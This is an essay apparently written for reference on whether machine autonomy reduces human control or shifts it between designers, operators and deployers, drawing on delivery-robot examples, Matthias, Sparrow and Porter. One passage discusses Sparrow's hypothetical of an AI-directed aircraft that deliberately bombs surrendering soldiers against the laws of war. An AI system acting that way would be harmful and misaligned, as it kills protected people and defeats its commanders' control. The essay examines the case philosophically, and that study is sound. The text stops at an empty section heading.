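# Whether increasing machine autonomy reduces human control or redistributes it

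## What autonomy, control and responsibility mean here

Robots, vehicles, aircraft and weapons now carry out many tasks that a person once had to direct step by step. Machine autonomy is a machine's capacity and permission to do a task without such direction. Control is the power to make a machine's behaviour fit one's aims, whether by steering it, stopping it, designing it, configuring it or deciding where it runs. People who study these machines disagree about how growing autonomy affects human control. On the reduction view, humans as a whole have less control. On the redistribution view, control passes from the person operating the machine to other people, such as the engineers who write the software or the company that chooses the streets. A third view defines control by what the machine responds to and gives little weight to whether anyone can step in. The dispute matters in practice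 because responsibility usually follows control, and someone still has to answer for injuries caused by a machine that nobody was steering.

Three parties can control a machine. The designer builds and updates it, the operator deploys, runs or supervises it, and the user is the person it serves. One party may fill more than one role. For example, the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner is both its operator and its user.

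### A delivery robot in three versions

In an invented example, a grocery company uses small robots to carry shopping along the pavement to customers' doors. It could run them in three ways. It could hire remote drivers, each of whom steers one robot by camera for the whole trip (the steered robot). It could let the robots drive themselves while one supervisor watches eight of them on a screen and can redirect or halt any one (the supervised robot). Or it could let them drive themselves with nobody watching, and a robot with no way forward would stop and send a request to a remote assistant (the on-call robot).

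| Decision | Steered robot | Supervised robot | On-call robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Remote driver | Designer's software; supervisor can change it | Designer's software; remote assistant can suggest another way, on request only |
| Speed limit | Company sets the cap; remote driver picks a speed below it | Company sets the cap, within the designer's maximum | Company sets the cap, within the designer's maximum |
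| Reaction to a pedestrian | Remote driver | Designer's software; supervisor only if she is watching that robot in time | Designer's software |
| Emergency stop | Remote driver | Designer's software or supervisor | Designer's software |
| Area of operation | Company, within the city's permit | Company, within the city's permit | Company, within the city's permit |

The same people decide the area of operation throughout, and control over the speed limit barely shifts, but control over the reaction to a pedestrian transfers completely.

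Standards bodies draw similar lines for road vehicles. BSI (2023), the British standards organisation, defines remote driving as including safety-critical intervention in a vehicle's driving from beyond line of sight. Remote assistance helps a vehicle continue its trip, for instance by giving it revised goals or tasks. BSI expressly excludes the driving task and any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance, so the remote assistant in the table has no emergency stop. The engineering body SAE (2021) gives the example of a driverless vehicle stuck behind a double-parked one, which it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line into oncoming traffic. The vehicle alerts a person in the fleet's operations centre. If she takes over the driving, this is remote driving, but if she sends guidance and leaves the manoeuvre to the vehicle, it is remote assistance. AVSC (2023),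 in a best-practice document for automated vehicles, describes remote assistance as guidance "without direct control of the vehicle".

### Two senses of machine autonomy

In moral philosophy, autonomy often means free will, or acting on motives that are authentically one's own. Roboticists use the word in a weaker sense, and the dispute about control does not depend on whether a machine has a will.

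*A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) reviewed 500 papers from four leading venues in that field. Of these, 235 stated or implied a definition of autonomy, and 238 others used the word only as a label. In 178 of the 235, autonomy meant the degree to which the human operator is uninvolved while the robot runs. Under that definition, "more autonomy, less operator involvement" is true by definition, so no experiment could test it. Defining autonomy by what a machine is able and permitted to do at least leaves open whether humans in general lose control.

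A machine's capacity to act alone is separate from its permission to do so. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues use "self-sufficiency" for how well a machine can manage a task unaided, and "self-directedness" for how far people let it act free of outside direction. NASA's early Mars rovers, for example, could do more alone than NASA let them do. Failure would have been too serious, so a sizeable team of engineers managed them in detail. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error is over-trust, where people give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. The grocery company would be under-relying on a robot that crosses side streets perfectly well if it made the robot wait for approval at every kerb. It would be over-trusting the same robot if it sent it out in heavy snow that blinds its cameras.

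*Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* sets a higher bar for self-directedness, defining it as an agent's capability to choose its own goals. No delivery robot meets that definition, because it plans its route but doesn't choose its customers. The article also takes a more useful idea from the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, that an agent is autonomous in relation to another agent and a particular task. The on-call robot is autonomous from the remote assistant when it steers round a pram, but depends on her when a skip blocks the pavement.

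The distinction between a robot's capability and its permission to use that capability matters for control because a more capable robot takes no decision away from anybody until someone lets it use the capability. Bradshaw and colleagues insist that this someone is always a person.

### Levels of automation

Engineers have mostly put autonomy on a single scale. The best-known scale, by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, dates from the 1970s and has ten levels. The machine does only what a human operator requires at the bottom, offers options for the human to choose from further up, and makes every decision itself at the top. SAE's scale for cars runs from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full driving automation). Beer, Fisk and Rogers, in *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, proposed a ten-point scale for service robots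 that starts at teleoperation. They added that the important question is what a robot should do, and that its capabilities do not determine the answer.

A cruder vocabulary has three terms. A human is in the loop if the machine waits for her action or approval, on the loop if it acts unless she intervenes, and out of the loop if she takes no part while it acts. The steered robot has a human in the loop, and the supervised robot has one on the loop. The on-call robot is harder to classify because, on the same trip, it has no human in the loop when dealing with pedestrians but has one when the pavement is blocked.

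For a similar reason, the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) advised the Pentagon to stop using levels. The board, a committee of outside advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, had seen the armed services spend heavily on defining autonomy and on development plans that treated each level as a step towards the next. It thought they had misread Sheridan, whose levels described how a human and a machine share the work at a given moment. A mission involves many functions, some of them simultaneous, and each can divide the work between human and computer differently. A system can therefore be at several levels at once, which makes "build a Level 6 vehicle" a poor instruction to an engineer. The instruction also directs effort at the computer, although performance depends on the computer and crew together. The board found that such plans had produced brittle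 designs and that the services had to add staff to fill the gaps.

The Defense Science Board wanted designers to replace levels of autonomy with a statement of what the human and the computer each do for every function, in each phase of a mission and at each rank from vehicle operator to mission commander. The table above does this on a small scale. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 proposal for hospital robots, also drops the single label and asks clinics to report separately on several matters, including who sets the goals, who approves high-risk actions and who can override the system.

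A single scale from "human does everything" to "machine does everything" also presupposes that autonomy reduces human control, because each step up must take something from the human. Kim and colleagues call this the zero-sum assumption, on which 90% human involvement implies 10% robot involvement. They prefer to measure the two independently, since a drone swarm can pursue its goals very actively while its human operator is busy too. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman similarly plotted automation and human control on separate axes and urged designers to aim for high levels of both.

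Treating automation and human control as separate axes allows both to be high, but it doesn't show how often engineers achieve this. Shneiderman's followers don't fully agree with him about systems with high automation and low human control. He put airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers in this category because they must act before any human could, and he considered them acceptable after very careful design and testing. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) treats the same combination as "excessive autonomy", a fault in itself. Much of this disagreement disappears once we specify whose control is low. The driver has no control over an airbag at the instant it fires, although the engineers who set the conditions for firing had a great deal.

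### Four kinds of control

We therefore need to distinguish who holds control over a machine and when. Direct control means choosing the machine's actions as they happen. The remote driver of the steered robot has direct control over that one robot until the trip ends.

Supervisory control is setting goals, watching, and stepping in when needed. The supervisor with eight robots on her screen exercises it at intervals. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, a 2026 interview study, distinguishes a fully teleoperated robot, which needs interaction during the entire task, from a delivery robot, which needs supervision and periodic orders. The remote assistant has a more limited form of supervisory control, since she sees a robot only after it has sent a request for help.

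The designer has control by design, and exercises it before the robot leaves the depot and again with every software update. One change to the braking rule alters every robot of that model, which no remote driver can do. But a designer can also leave much of a robot's behaviour unspecified. Kim and colleagues contrast a robot that follows exact instructions (forward one metre, turn left) with one that receives a destination and works out the path as it runs. They use the term "non-deterministic autonomy" for the degree to which nobody specified the behaviour beforehand, and admit that it is unclear how to measure it. When a robot has a lot of this autonomy, the designer has shaped its tendencies but has not chosen its particular movements, so control by design can shrink too.

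The remaining kind of decision concerns deployment. Before and between trips, the grocery company and the city that issues the permit decide which streets the robots can use, at what hours and in what weather, and whether to withdraw the fleet after an accident. The company also decides how many robots each of its supervisors oversees, which determines how much control a supervisor can really exercise.

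### Conditions and kinds of responsibility

*Computing and Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012) sets out at least three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share. The person must have a causal connection to the outcome, which ordinarily means some control over it. She must have been able to know and consider the possible consequences of her actions. And she must have been free to choose how to act.

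Suppose one of the grocery robots knocks down a man who steps out from behind a van. If a remote driver was steering and could have braked, she plausibly meets all three conditions. If a remote assistant was only on call, she had no causal part in the collision. The engineers who wrote the braking software did, though they may have had no way to foresee this situation. The supervisor's responsibility in the supervised version is harder to judge, because she had a stop button but was looking at another of the eight robots the company had assigned her.

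In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients, and the overdoses contributed to three deaths. One operator testified that she had grown used to cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety, and so failed to notice when the machine was set to overdose a patient. She had a causal role but very little knowledge. Faulty software, poor testing and exaggerated claims of reliability also contributed, and the investigators found it hard to blame any single person. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that as people become less able to control or intervene in what computers do, there may be a worse problem, a responsibility gap, in which nobody meets the conditions for responsibility for a harm, though it seems that somebody should.

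"Responsible" also has several meanings, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that they overlap. It can mean being to blame for a past fault, or having a duty to do something in the future, such as keep watch or fix the braking rule. It can also mean being answerable, which is the obligation to explain what happened and, where needed, to make amends. Legal liability is the damages or penalty that the law imposes, and a legislature may place it on a party who did nothing wrong. After the collision, these could fall on four different parties. The company might owe the man compensation although no individual deserves blame, and the designer might have a duty to change the software whatever a court decides about compensation.

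### The two views as claims

The reduction view is that as machine autonomy rises, humans' total control over the machine's behaviour falls. The redistribution view is that as machine autonomy rises, control shifts between humans, and its timing and form change. These views are compatible as stated, because total control can fall while the remaining control is redistributed.

The two claims are easier still to reconcile when the reduction claim is only about the operator. Suppose the grocery company replaces its steered robots with on-call ones. Its employee in the control room no longer decides how to react to a pedestrian or when to make an emergency stop. The designer's engineers now decide both, in advance and for the whole fleet. The operator has less control because some of it has moved to the engineers, so people can argue over whether control was reduced or redistributed without contradicting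 each other.

The two views conflict once the defender of redistribution adds that total human control need not fall. That claim is hard to test because control has no unit, so nobody knows how many split-second decisions by a remote driver equal one braking rule for a thousand robots. But we can ask whether any human can still secure a particular aim. Suppose the aim is that robots give wheelchairs a wide berth. Forty remote drivers would each do this somewhat differently, while the designer can make every robot do it. Now suppose a child runs across the pavement in a cardboard costume unlike anything in the robot's test data. A remote driver could have seen a child and stopped. In the on-call version, no human can do anything in that second, and the designer never thought of the case. The Defense Science Board described the same trade-off in military systems, where added autonomy brought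 precision in situations that engineers had modelled but brittleness in others. Whether humans collectively have lost control therefore depends on how often unforeseen cases arise, how much harm they do, and how quickly someone can fix the software afterwards.

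## The case that autonomy reduces human control

The best-known argument for the reduction view is about responsibility. Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) traces that gap to a loss of control over machines that learn, and much of the article is about how different kinds of software weaken the programmer's control over the result. Three years later, Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about weapons by a different argument. If either is right, some of the control that operators lose doesn't pass to anybody.

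### Matthias's argument

The argument has four steps.

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives in the light of them.
2. To control a machine, she must be able to predict what it will do, or else to watch it and step in.
3. When a machine goes on learning in use, neither its designer nor its operator can predict its behaviour, and often nobody can supervise it either.
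4. So for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

Matthias supports the second step with an account of operating manuals. A manual lists what the machine will do in normal use, so the operator can use the machine to carry out her own decisions. When she switches it on, she therefore takes over control and responsibility from the manufacturer. If the machine does something that isn't on the list, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. The manual need not be written down. Everyone knows what a candle does, so a man who burns his house down with one is to blame, but if the candle explodes, we blame the maker. Nobody can write such a list for a machine that changes its own rules.

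Matthias's clearest example of the third step is a lift system in a ninety-floor tower. Software decides where the sixteen lifts wait when idle, and it learns from the traffic. If a conference takes over floor 34 for a week, the software should learn to leave lifts there, then unlearn this afterwards. It learns by trial and error, so some errors are certain. One might strand an executive for half an hour and make him miss a meeting, costing his firm a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that total waiting time will eventually approach the minimum, but it cannot predict what one lift will do on a particular afternoon, and by then the software has changed its original settings. Matthias also imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that adjusts its gait to save its battery, learns to gallop and runs into a small child.

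Another of his examples gives the reduction view less support. A technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars by radio. The signal takes 20 minutes to arrive, there is a sandstorm, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost, as it does with other accidents. He then gives the vehicle software that learns which terrain is hard to cross, and has it fall into a hole again, with nobody responsible this time either. But the delay left the technician in the first case with very little control to lose, and a vehicle that can recognise bad ground is more likely to do what its owners want. Matthias has shown that people cannot predict every move of a learning machine, but not that they had more control before it could learn.

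### How the programmer's hold weakens

In a conventional program, the programmer writes every instruction. She can read and explain the whole program and correct any line, so she is responsible for every error. Matthias compares this with later kinds of programming.

The first loss of control is small. An expert system draws conclusions from a store of explicit facts and rules, such as rules for diagnosing faults in a motor. The programmer writes the rules, but the system searches for the ones to apply, so she no longer decides the order of the steps. She can still inspect the rules, find a bad one and fix it.

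Training a neural network adjusts a large table of numerical weights until the network's outputs match the examples. The network contains no explicit rules to inspect, and nobody can tell from the weights what it has learned. The programmer chooses the structure, inputs and outputs, but beyond that she can only run test cases and observe the results.

A reinforcement learning system tries actions and adjusts itself to the results. Because it keeps learning while in use, the designer's earlier tests may no longer describe how it behaves. The designer also has to permit errors, because the system improves by trying things out. Matthias thinks this breaks with the usual idea that a properly made machine makes no mistakes.

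Genetic programming takes even more control away from the designer. A genetic algorithm starts with many random candidate solutions, then repeatedly discards the worst and recombines the best. To find a way through a maze, it might breed strings of left and right turns, but the designer would still have chosen "left" and "right" as the options. In genetic programming, the candidates are themselves programs, so the designer only starts the process that produces the final software.

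An autonomous agent such as a space vehicle or a robot vacuum cleaner operates out of its maker's sight, so the maker may not learn that something has gone wrong until it is too late to intervene.

Matthias describes the whole sequence as a transfer of control from the designer to the machine and, where the machine learns in use, to its surroundings. Suppose the grocery company's delivery robots went on learning on the street. Dog walkers, cyclists and children who enjoy blocking the robots would all shape how they behaved, but none of these people would control the robots, since none could use this influence to get a result they wanted. The designer would lose control and no other person would gain it, so human control would be reduced rather than redistributed.

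The kinds of programming do not fall into a single order, though, and much of the difference between them comes from whether the machine keeps learning in use. A designer can train a neural network, stop the learning and install the same fixed network in every robot. The network will still be opaque, but what she learns from testing it will remain true because it no longer changes. Matthias's third step applies in full only to machines that keep changing after release.

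### Sparrow's argument by elimination

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that killing people when nobody accepts responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that war involves some accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to a kind of weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible.

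Sparrow imagines an uncrewed aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or mistaken its target. The AI may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human who did this would be tried for war crimes, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI does it.

Sparrow first considers the programmer, who is responsible if she was negligent, but she may not have been. The manufacturer may have warned the buyer that the machine could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle has accepted that risk. More importantly for Sparrow, a machine that learns from experience can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving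 home.

The commanding officer is a more natural choice to hold responsible, and the one armed forces prefer. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place, and is responsible when they do. Sparrow concedes that the same reasoning may apply to an autonomous weapon if its autonomy only makes it somewhat unpredictable. But these weapons are meant to choose targets. The officer's orders influence that choice but don't determine it, and the more the choice is the machine's own, the less fair it is to punish the officer.

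Sparrow argues that the machine cannot be held responsible either. Holding someone responsible makes sense only if we could punish them, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer in a way that would move us. We could dock a robot's wages or dismantle it, but no existing or planned weapon would suffer from this in that way. If one could, it would have moral claims of its own, and sending it to die would be as serious as sending a soldier. That would defeat the purpose of building it, which was to avoid soldiers' deaths.

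Sparrow compares using autonomous weapons to using child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes real decisions, so the commander doesn't fully control what the child does, yet the child doesn't understand enough to bear the blame. He expects that, for the foreseeable future, robot weapons will also act outside their commander's full control without being able to bear blame. Using them would then be unfair either to their victims, for whose deaths nobody would answer, or to the officer blamed for decisions she didn't make.

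Sparrow's argument is weakest in the officer's case. He is writing about machines that act on something like their own beliefs and values, and he says that a missile which only steers itself to a target raises no new question. Machine autonomy in the roboticist's sense is much closer to the missile, so the artillery comparison still holds for it. Zoë Porter's doctoral thesis, *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (2021), adds that a machine which kills deliberately, for reasons and with full knowledge, would seem to be as responsible as a human in the same role. The example of the child soldier partly answers her, since a child can have reasons without being responsible. But Porter also sees a tension between Sparrow's statement that the officer accepts the risk when she sends the weapon out and his refusal to hold the officer responsible when the harm occurs.

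### The argument without a machine that chooses

Speed, opacity, learning after release and interaction between machines can each put a machine's behaviour beyond human control, even if the machine has no aims of its own. The view that autonomy reduces human control therefore does not depend on Sparrow's strong kind of autonomy.

In *From coder to creator* (2009), Matthias argued that people cannot check some machines' decisions as they happen, because the machines have wider senses, faster processing and better memory. His earlier article also gives an economic reason for leaving machines unsupervised. A machine that detects lung cancer is meant for rural areas with no senior pathologist, and nobody would need it if every machine came with a pathologist to check it. Sparrow expects combat to reduce supervision too. Air combat may require decisions faster than a person can make them, and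 an enemy can attack the radio link to a human overseer. Once one country has weapons that work without oversight, others have a strong incentive to copy it.

Opacity can weaken control even where a human still decides. Sparrow describes research on cockpit displays in which a computer interprets the radar data and shows the pilot icons marked friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision on whether to fire, but she relies on the computer's judgement, which she has no time to examine.

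The number of people and machines involved adds to the difficulty. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) gives the example of an automated car. One company makes the car, a second supplies its digital systems, and a third supplies the machine learning, which may use data from many other drivers. Public agencies set the standards and license the person in the driving seat. A crash could be avoidable in principle even though none of these parties could reasonably have predicted or prevented it alone. This is the problem of many hands, and machine learning makes it worse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large bureaucracies had the same problem before any machine could learn.

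Interactions between machines can also produce behaviour that no designer programmed into any of them. Suppose two companies' delivery robots meet on a narrow pavement. Each company has programmed its robots to reverse when something blocks the way, and has tested this thoroughly. Both robots reverse, and one of them backs into a queue at a bus stop. Neither designer chose this outcome or could have found it by testing her own robot alone, and it was over before a remote assistant could have looked at a screen. Engineers call this emergent behaviour. As Porter explains, it arises from interactions among a machine's parts or between the machine and the world, so controlling each part does not give anyone complete control of the whole.

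### How much control unpredictability removes

In her thesis, Porter accepts part of this argument and tries to identify which part. She sets aside negligence and looks at harms that conscientious people did not foresee. Because people may foresee what a machine does without foreseeing the harm that follows, she separates the two and finds four ways an unforeseen harm can happen.

| Route to harm | Did people foresee what the machine would do? | Example |
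|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Yes | A woman uses her self-driving car on a road she wrongly believes to be within its approved conditions |
| Genuine accident | Yes | A missile destroys the right munitions factory, and the debris pollutes a village's only clean water |
| Emergent behaviour | No | A care home's lifting robot reacts to an unusual instruction combined with the noise of a lawnmower, and wrenches a resident's shoulders |
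| Undetected error | No | The same robot has a software bug that stops it from coping with irregular instructions |

Porter then argues that people keep some kinds of control in these cases and lose others. They lose direct control, but that is true of every autonomous machine by definition. They still originate the behaviour, because some people decided to build the machine and others to switch it on. The link between the machine's behaviour and human reasons weakens, however. A learning system may act on features of its data that would never figure in a person's reasoning, and with emergent behaviour the link breaks completely. When the cause is a human mistake, the machine is still following somebody's reasoning, though the reasoning is bad. People may also have the power to step in but be unable to use it. In one of Porter's cases, a car asks its passenger to take over before it hits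 a child, but gives her too little time to do so. Porter concludes that the claim of lost control is sometimes true but easily exaggerated.

Critics of the unpredictability argument have three replies, and Matthias anticipated versions of the first two in his footnotes. One is that a designer can know how often a machine will fail without foreseeing each failure. Matthias dismisses this because knowing that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance is no guarantee against errors, and so doesn't establish who is responsible. This seems too quick as a point about control. A designer who knows that one kerb crossing in ten thousand goes wrong can improve the robot, restrict it or decline to release it, and Porter counts harm that falls within a known error rate as foreseen. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, object to a related proposal, that society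 should write off failures as accidents once the risk is tolerably low. They argue that an employee who makes fewer mistakes than her colleagues is still responsible for the wrongs she does commit. Their objection counts against treating a low failure rate as an excuse, but it doesn't make knowing the rate any less useful.

A different weakness of the reply is that a failure rate covers only the conditions and kinds of failure that somebody thought to measure. Porter draws on the distinction between risk, where we can put probabilities on the outcomes, and uncertainty, where we can't. Designers and regulators often have to treat uncertainty as risk to set a threshold at all. Nobody had accounted for the lawnmower and the unusual instruction, and a case like that can show that the calculated rate was wrong.

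A second reply is that people still control whether to release an unpredictable machine, as the grocery company does when it chooses to put robots on the pavement. Matthias grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings, but he distinguishes this from responsibility for what a particular lift does. He adds that there may be no safer system to sell, because he thinks simpler, fixed programs can't handle such tasks. He does not excuse companies entirely, though. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), he said that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

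Porter agrees that people choose to release these machines, but she argues that choosing a cause is not the same as choosing all its effects. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke make a similar point with a traveller who goes on holiday knowing she might be mugged. If she is mugged, we don't hold her responsible. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the traveller risks her own safety and we can blame the mugger. The grocery company puts other people at risk, and there may be no one else to blame for the harm.

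Porter's own solution is delegation. A drunk driver has little control when he hits someone, but we hold him responsible because he had control when he decided to drink and drive. Someone who hands a task to an autonomous machine likewise chooses to give up control over how the machine does it. The machine acts in her place and with her authority, so Porter argues that she must answer for the consequences as if she had acted herself, and so must the developers who prepared the machine for the task and the regulators who approved it. Whether they also deserve blame depends on how they weighed the risk and whether the purpose was good enough to justify imposing it on others. For a car owner, a more convenient trip to the supermarket might not be a good enough purpose.

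If Porter's argument works, it closes the responsibility gap without restoring any control. The drunk driver is responsible for the swerve despite being unable to prevent it, and Porter assumes that control sometimes lapses after the handover. A person can therefore reject Matthias's conclusion about responsibility and keep his claim about control. Showing that someone will be held responsible for the harm is not enough to defend the redistribution view.

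The third reply is that designers can limit what a machine may do without predicting what it will do. This is the most direct answer to the claim about control, and Matthias's own examples support it. The programmer of the cancer detector could not prevent every error, but he made the machine report cancer when in doubt, so that most of its errors would be false alarms rather than missed tumours. The grocery company can cap its robots at walking pace and make them stop at the edge of the permitted area, whatever they have learned.

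But such limits apply to the machine's behaviour, and harm also depends on where the machine is and what is happening around it. Porter's missile stayed within its limits and hit the factory it was meant to hit. She also describes a gap between what designers intend and what they manage to specify, which grows with the complexity of the machine and its surroundings. Tighter limits would prevent some harms but would reduce the adaptability that made a learning machine worth having. A delivery robot that moves at walking pace and stops whenever it is unsure can still block the only ramp out of a burning building. The designer can write a rule to keep ramps clear, but only after someone has foreseen the problem.

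## The case that autonomy redistributes human control

Defenders of the redistribution view start with the people who decided what a machine would do, where it would run and how often it could fail, whereas Matthias and Sparrow ask who controls a machine that is already running. Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman, who defend the redistribution view, answer Matthias directly in *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (Technology and Society, 2017). They argue that if a responsibility gap ever appears, it will be because people decided to deploy machines without knowing how the machines would behave, not because the technology is complex.

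Johnson and Noorman concede that people will understand in general how a learning machine works but won't be able to control it directly or fully predict what it does in a particular situation. They think people will still have to answer a familiar question, which is whether the machine is reliable and safe enough for its task. So if people release a machine for which no one can fairly be held responsible, they will have chosen to trust a learning algorithm and to do without the social practices that would have made someone responsible.

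### What the word "autonomy" leaves out

Johnson and Noorman attribute some of the confusion to vocabulary. Computer scientists may call a machine autonomous because it is highly automated, navigates using an internal model of its surroundings, or merely responds to its sensors. People who take the technical term to imply free will may conclude that the machine can be responsible for what it does, or that the humans behind it are less responsible. Calling a machine "autonomous" is a metaphor that makes its behaviour seem to originate with the machine.

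Their remedy is to specify which tasks a machine does alone, and under what conditions. People call some military drones autonomous because they can take off from and land on an aircraft carrier, which is a very different task from choosing targets in combat. A drone may also fly itself between waypoints only in normal conditions. An operator then has to watch for abnormal ones, which requires knowing and understanding the aircraft's status at all times. Other people have decided what counts as normal. Under the Defense Science Board's own definition of autonomy, a machine governs itself "within programmed boundaries", which someone has to choose.

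Johnson and Noorman (2014), in *Principles for the Future Development of Artificial Agents*, point out that when an autonomous car takes over some of the driver's tasks, such as steering and pressing pedals, people still maintain the software, switch the car on and decide when and where to go. Before that, developers watched test cars and adjusted them, and someone judged the cars ready for public roads. The car also relies on traffic lights and on other drivers who have learned the rules. Johnson and Noorman call this arrangement of objects and social practices a sociotechnical system, and they think nobody can explain what the car does, or why it fails, by looking at the car alone.

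Johnson and Noorman give the example of a hospital robot that finds its own way around the wards so that doctors can treat patients remotely. If it hurts someone, we would naturally look at its engineers and whoever was operating it. They also include the hospital, which had to train the staff who run and maintain the robot, and the hospital's buyers, who had to check that it would not conflict with existing procedures.

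This changes the question about responsibility. Matthias asks whether anyone could have predicted what the machine did in a particular case, and often nobody could. Johnson and Noorman ask who judged the testing sufficient, who defined normal conditions and who was responsible for monitoring the machine. Those questions can usually be answered, even for a machine that learns.

But the argument has limits. When a task passes from a driver to a machine, control over that task doesn't automatically pass to another person. The hospital's buyers have a say in whether to bring in the robot, but not in how it reacts to a trolley. Johnson and Noorman's 2014 paper also assumes, rather than derives, the principle that humans are always responsible for machines. Matthias thinks it would be unfair to hold people responsible for some machine actions, and they can't refute him by assuming the opposite.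 Their claim about causes is stronger because it doesn't need the principle, since a responsibility gap can arise only if someone deploys the machine.

### Machines that carry people's intentions

Johnson had made a related argument in 2006, which Noorman summarises in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She argued that computers are not moral agents because they have no mental states and no purposes arising from a freedom to act. But their design reflects their designers' intentions, which users put into effect when they switch the machine on. When the on-call delivery robot waits at a kerb, an engineer's wish to protect pedestrians and a customer's wish for groceries both shape its behaviour. Johnson therefore wants moral evaluation to cover the designer, the machine and the user together. She warns that if we treat the machine as an independent agent, we lose sight of the people who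 could change it.

An accident described by the computing ethicist Donald Gotterbarn shows both the value and the limits of this idea. A programmer wrote software to move an X-ray device up or down a pole to whatever height a technician set, but didn't consider that a patient might be in the way. A technician later set the device to tabletop height without realising that a patient was still underneath, and it crushed the patient to death. The device had moved exactly as both people intended. Gotterbarn holds that programmers have a moral duty to consider such possibilities even where the law doesn't require it.

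People still had control over the device. The programmer could have asked how hospitals would use it, and the technician could have looked under it. The link between intention and behaviour is looser in a machine that learns. The designer of Matthias's robot dog intended it to save power but did not intend it to gallop into a child. We can still use Johnson's point to identify the people who gave the machine its purposes, but it doesn't show that they could have controlled what the machine did with them.

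Users can also defeat a designer's intentions. An alcohol lock prevents a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test, and some drivers got past early versions by using an air pump.

### The engineers' version

Engineers have reached a similar view by watching people work with machines. The Defense Science Board, which Bradshaw and colleagues quote with approval, told commanders that "all machines are supervised by humans to some degree", and that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that a thermostat runs a house's heating very well unaided, but its makers didn't design it to be an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. Even a Navy SEAL, whom most people would call highly autonomous, depends on his team. In *Bounded Autonomy*, a chapter on military AI, Schraagen (2024) compares machine autonomy with human rationality, which he says is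 always bounded.

Bradshaw and colleagues mainly argue that automating part of a job creates new ways in which people and the machine depend on each other. Many people assume instead that the machine takes over that part and the rest stays the same, which researchers call the substitution myth. The owner of a robot that does a household chore, for example, has to set its goals, monitor its progress and correct it, which takes different skills from doing the chore. Bradshaw and colleagues noted in 2013 that the most demanding uses of autonomous machines, such as NASA's rovers and disaster inspection robots, had all needed expert humans in crucial roles. They thought the US Navy had been short-sighted in hoping that more autonomous machines would let it run large ships with smaller crews.

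The new role may not leave people with spare time, either. Bradshaw and colleagues cite what David Woods and Erik Hollnagel call the law of stretched systems, which is that organisations use any improvement to get more work done, faster. If the grocery company's robots need less attention, the company will probably give the supervisor more of them.

The US Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) describes the airman's new role as deciding where and when to hand a function to the machine, weighing the risk, how much she trusts the machine and whether she can verify what it does. Her options range from fully manual operation to operation with no human intervention. But this choice gives her real control only if she can predict how the machine will behave after she hands over the function.

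Matthew Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, tested how well people keep track of a partner that works alone. Twenty-four students each played four versions of a computer game. The student moved a figure around nine rooms, looking for coloured blocks to deliver in a set order, and a software partner moved a second figure. The two could not see each other, and each saw only the blocks in its current room. The researchers programmed the partner to do its tasks perfectly and to report only when it finished one.

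| Version | What the student told the partner | What the partner's software settled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each small step, such as "go to this room" or "pick up this block" | Nothing beyond carrying out the step |
| 2 | Combined steps, such as "go to this room and enter it" | How to carry out the combined steps |
| 3 | "Find this colour" or "deliver it" | Which room to search next |
| 4 | "Achieve the goal" | Everything, including which colour to fetch |

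As the partner's autonomy rose, the students gave fewer commands and found it less demanding to work with. They also found it harder to know what the partner was doing and would do next. In the fourth version, the student and partner often carried blocks of the same colour, so one of them was wasting time, and the partner got in the student's way at doorways far more than in any other version. That version accounted for five of the ten blocks lost in the experiment.

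The results on speed are weaker. Average times first improved with autonomy and then got worse, but the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers stress that the most autonomous version was not the fastest for 83% of the students, but that is close to the 75% we would expect by chance if all four versions were equally fast.

The third version of the experiment clearly redistributed control. The choice of which room to search passed from the students to the researchers, who had written a rule sending the partner to the nearest unsearched room, copied from the way most human players searched. In the fourth version, however, nobody controlled whether the student and the partner duplicated each other's work, because the researchers could not know which block a particular student was carrying and the student had no way to tell the partner. A designer could probably restore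 much of that control by letting the two exchange information, which the researchers had deliberately left out. The experiment is therefore evidence about software in a simple simulation, with a partner that could not exchange information with the student, more than about machine autonomy in general.

### From the front desk to the software

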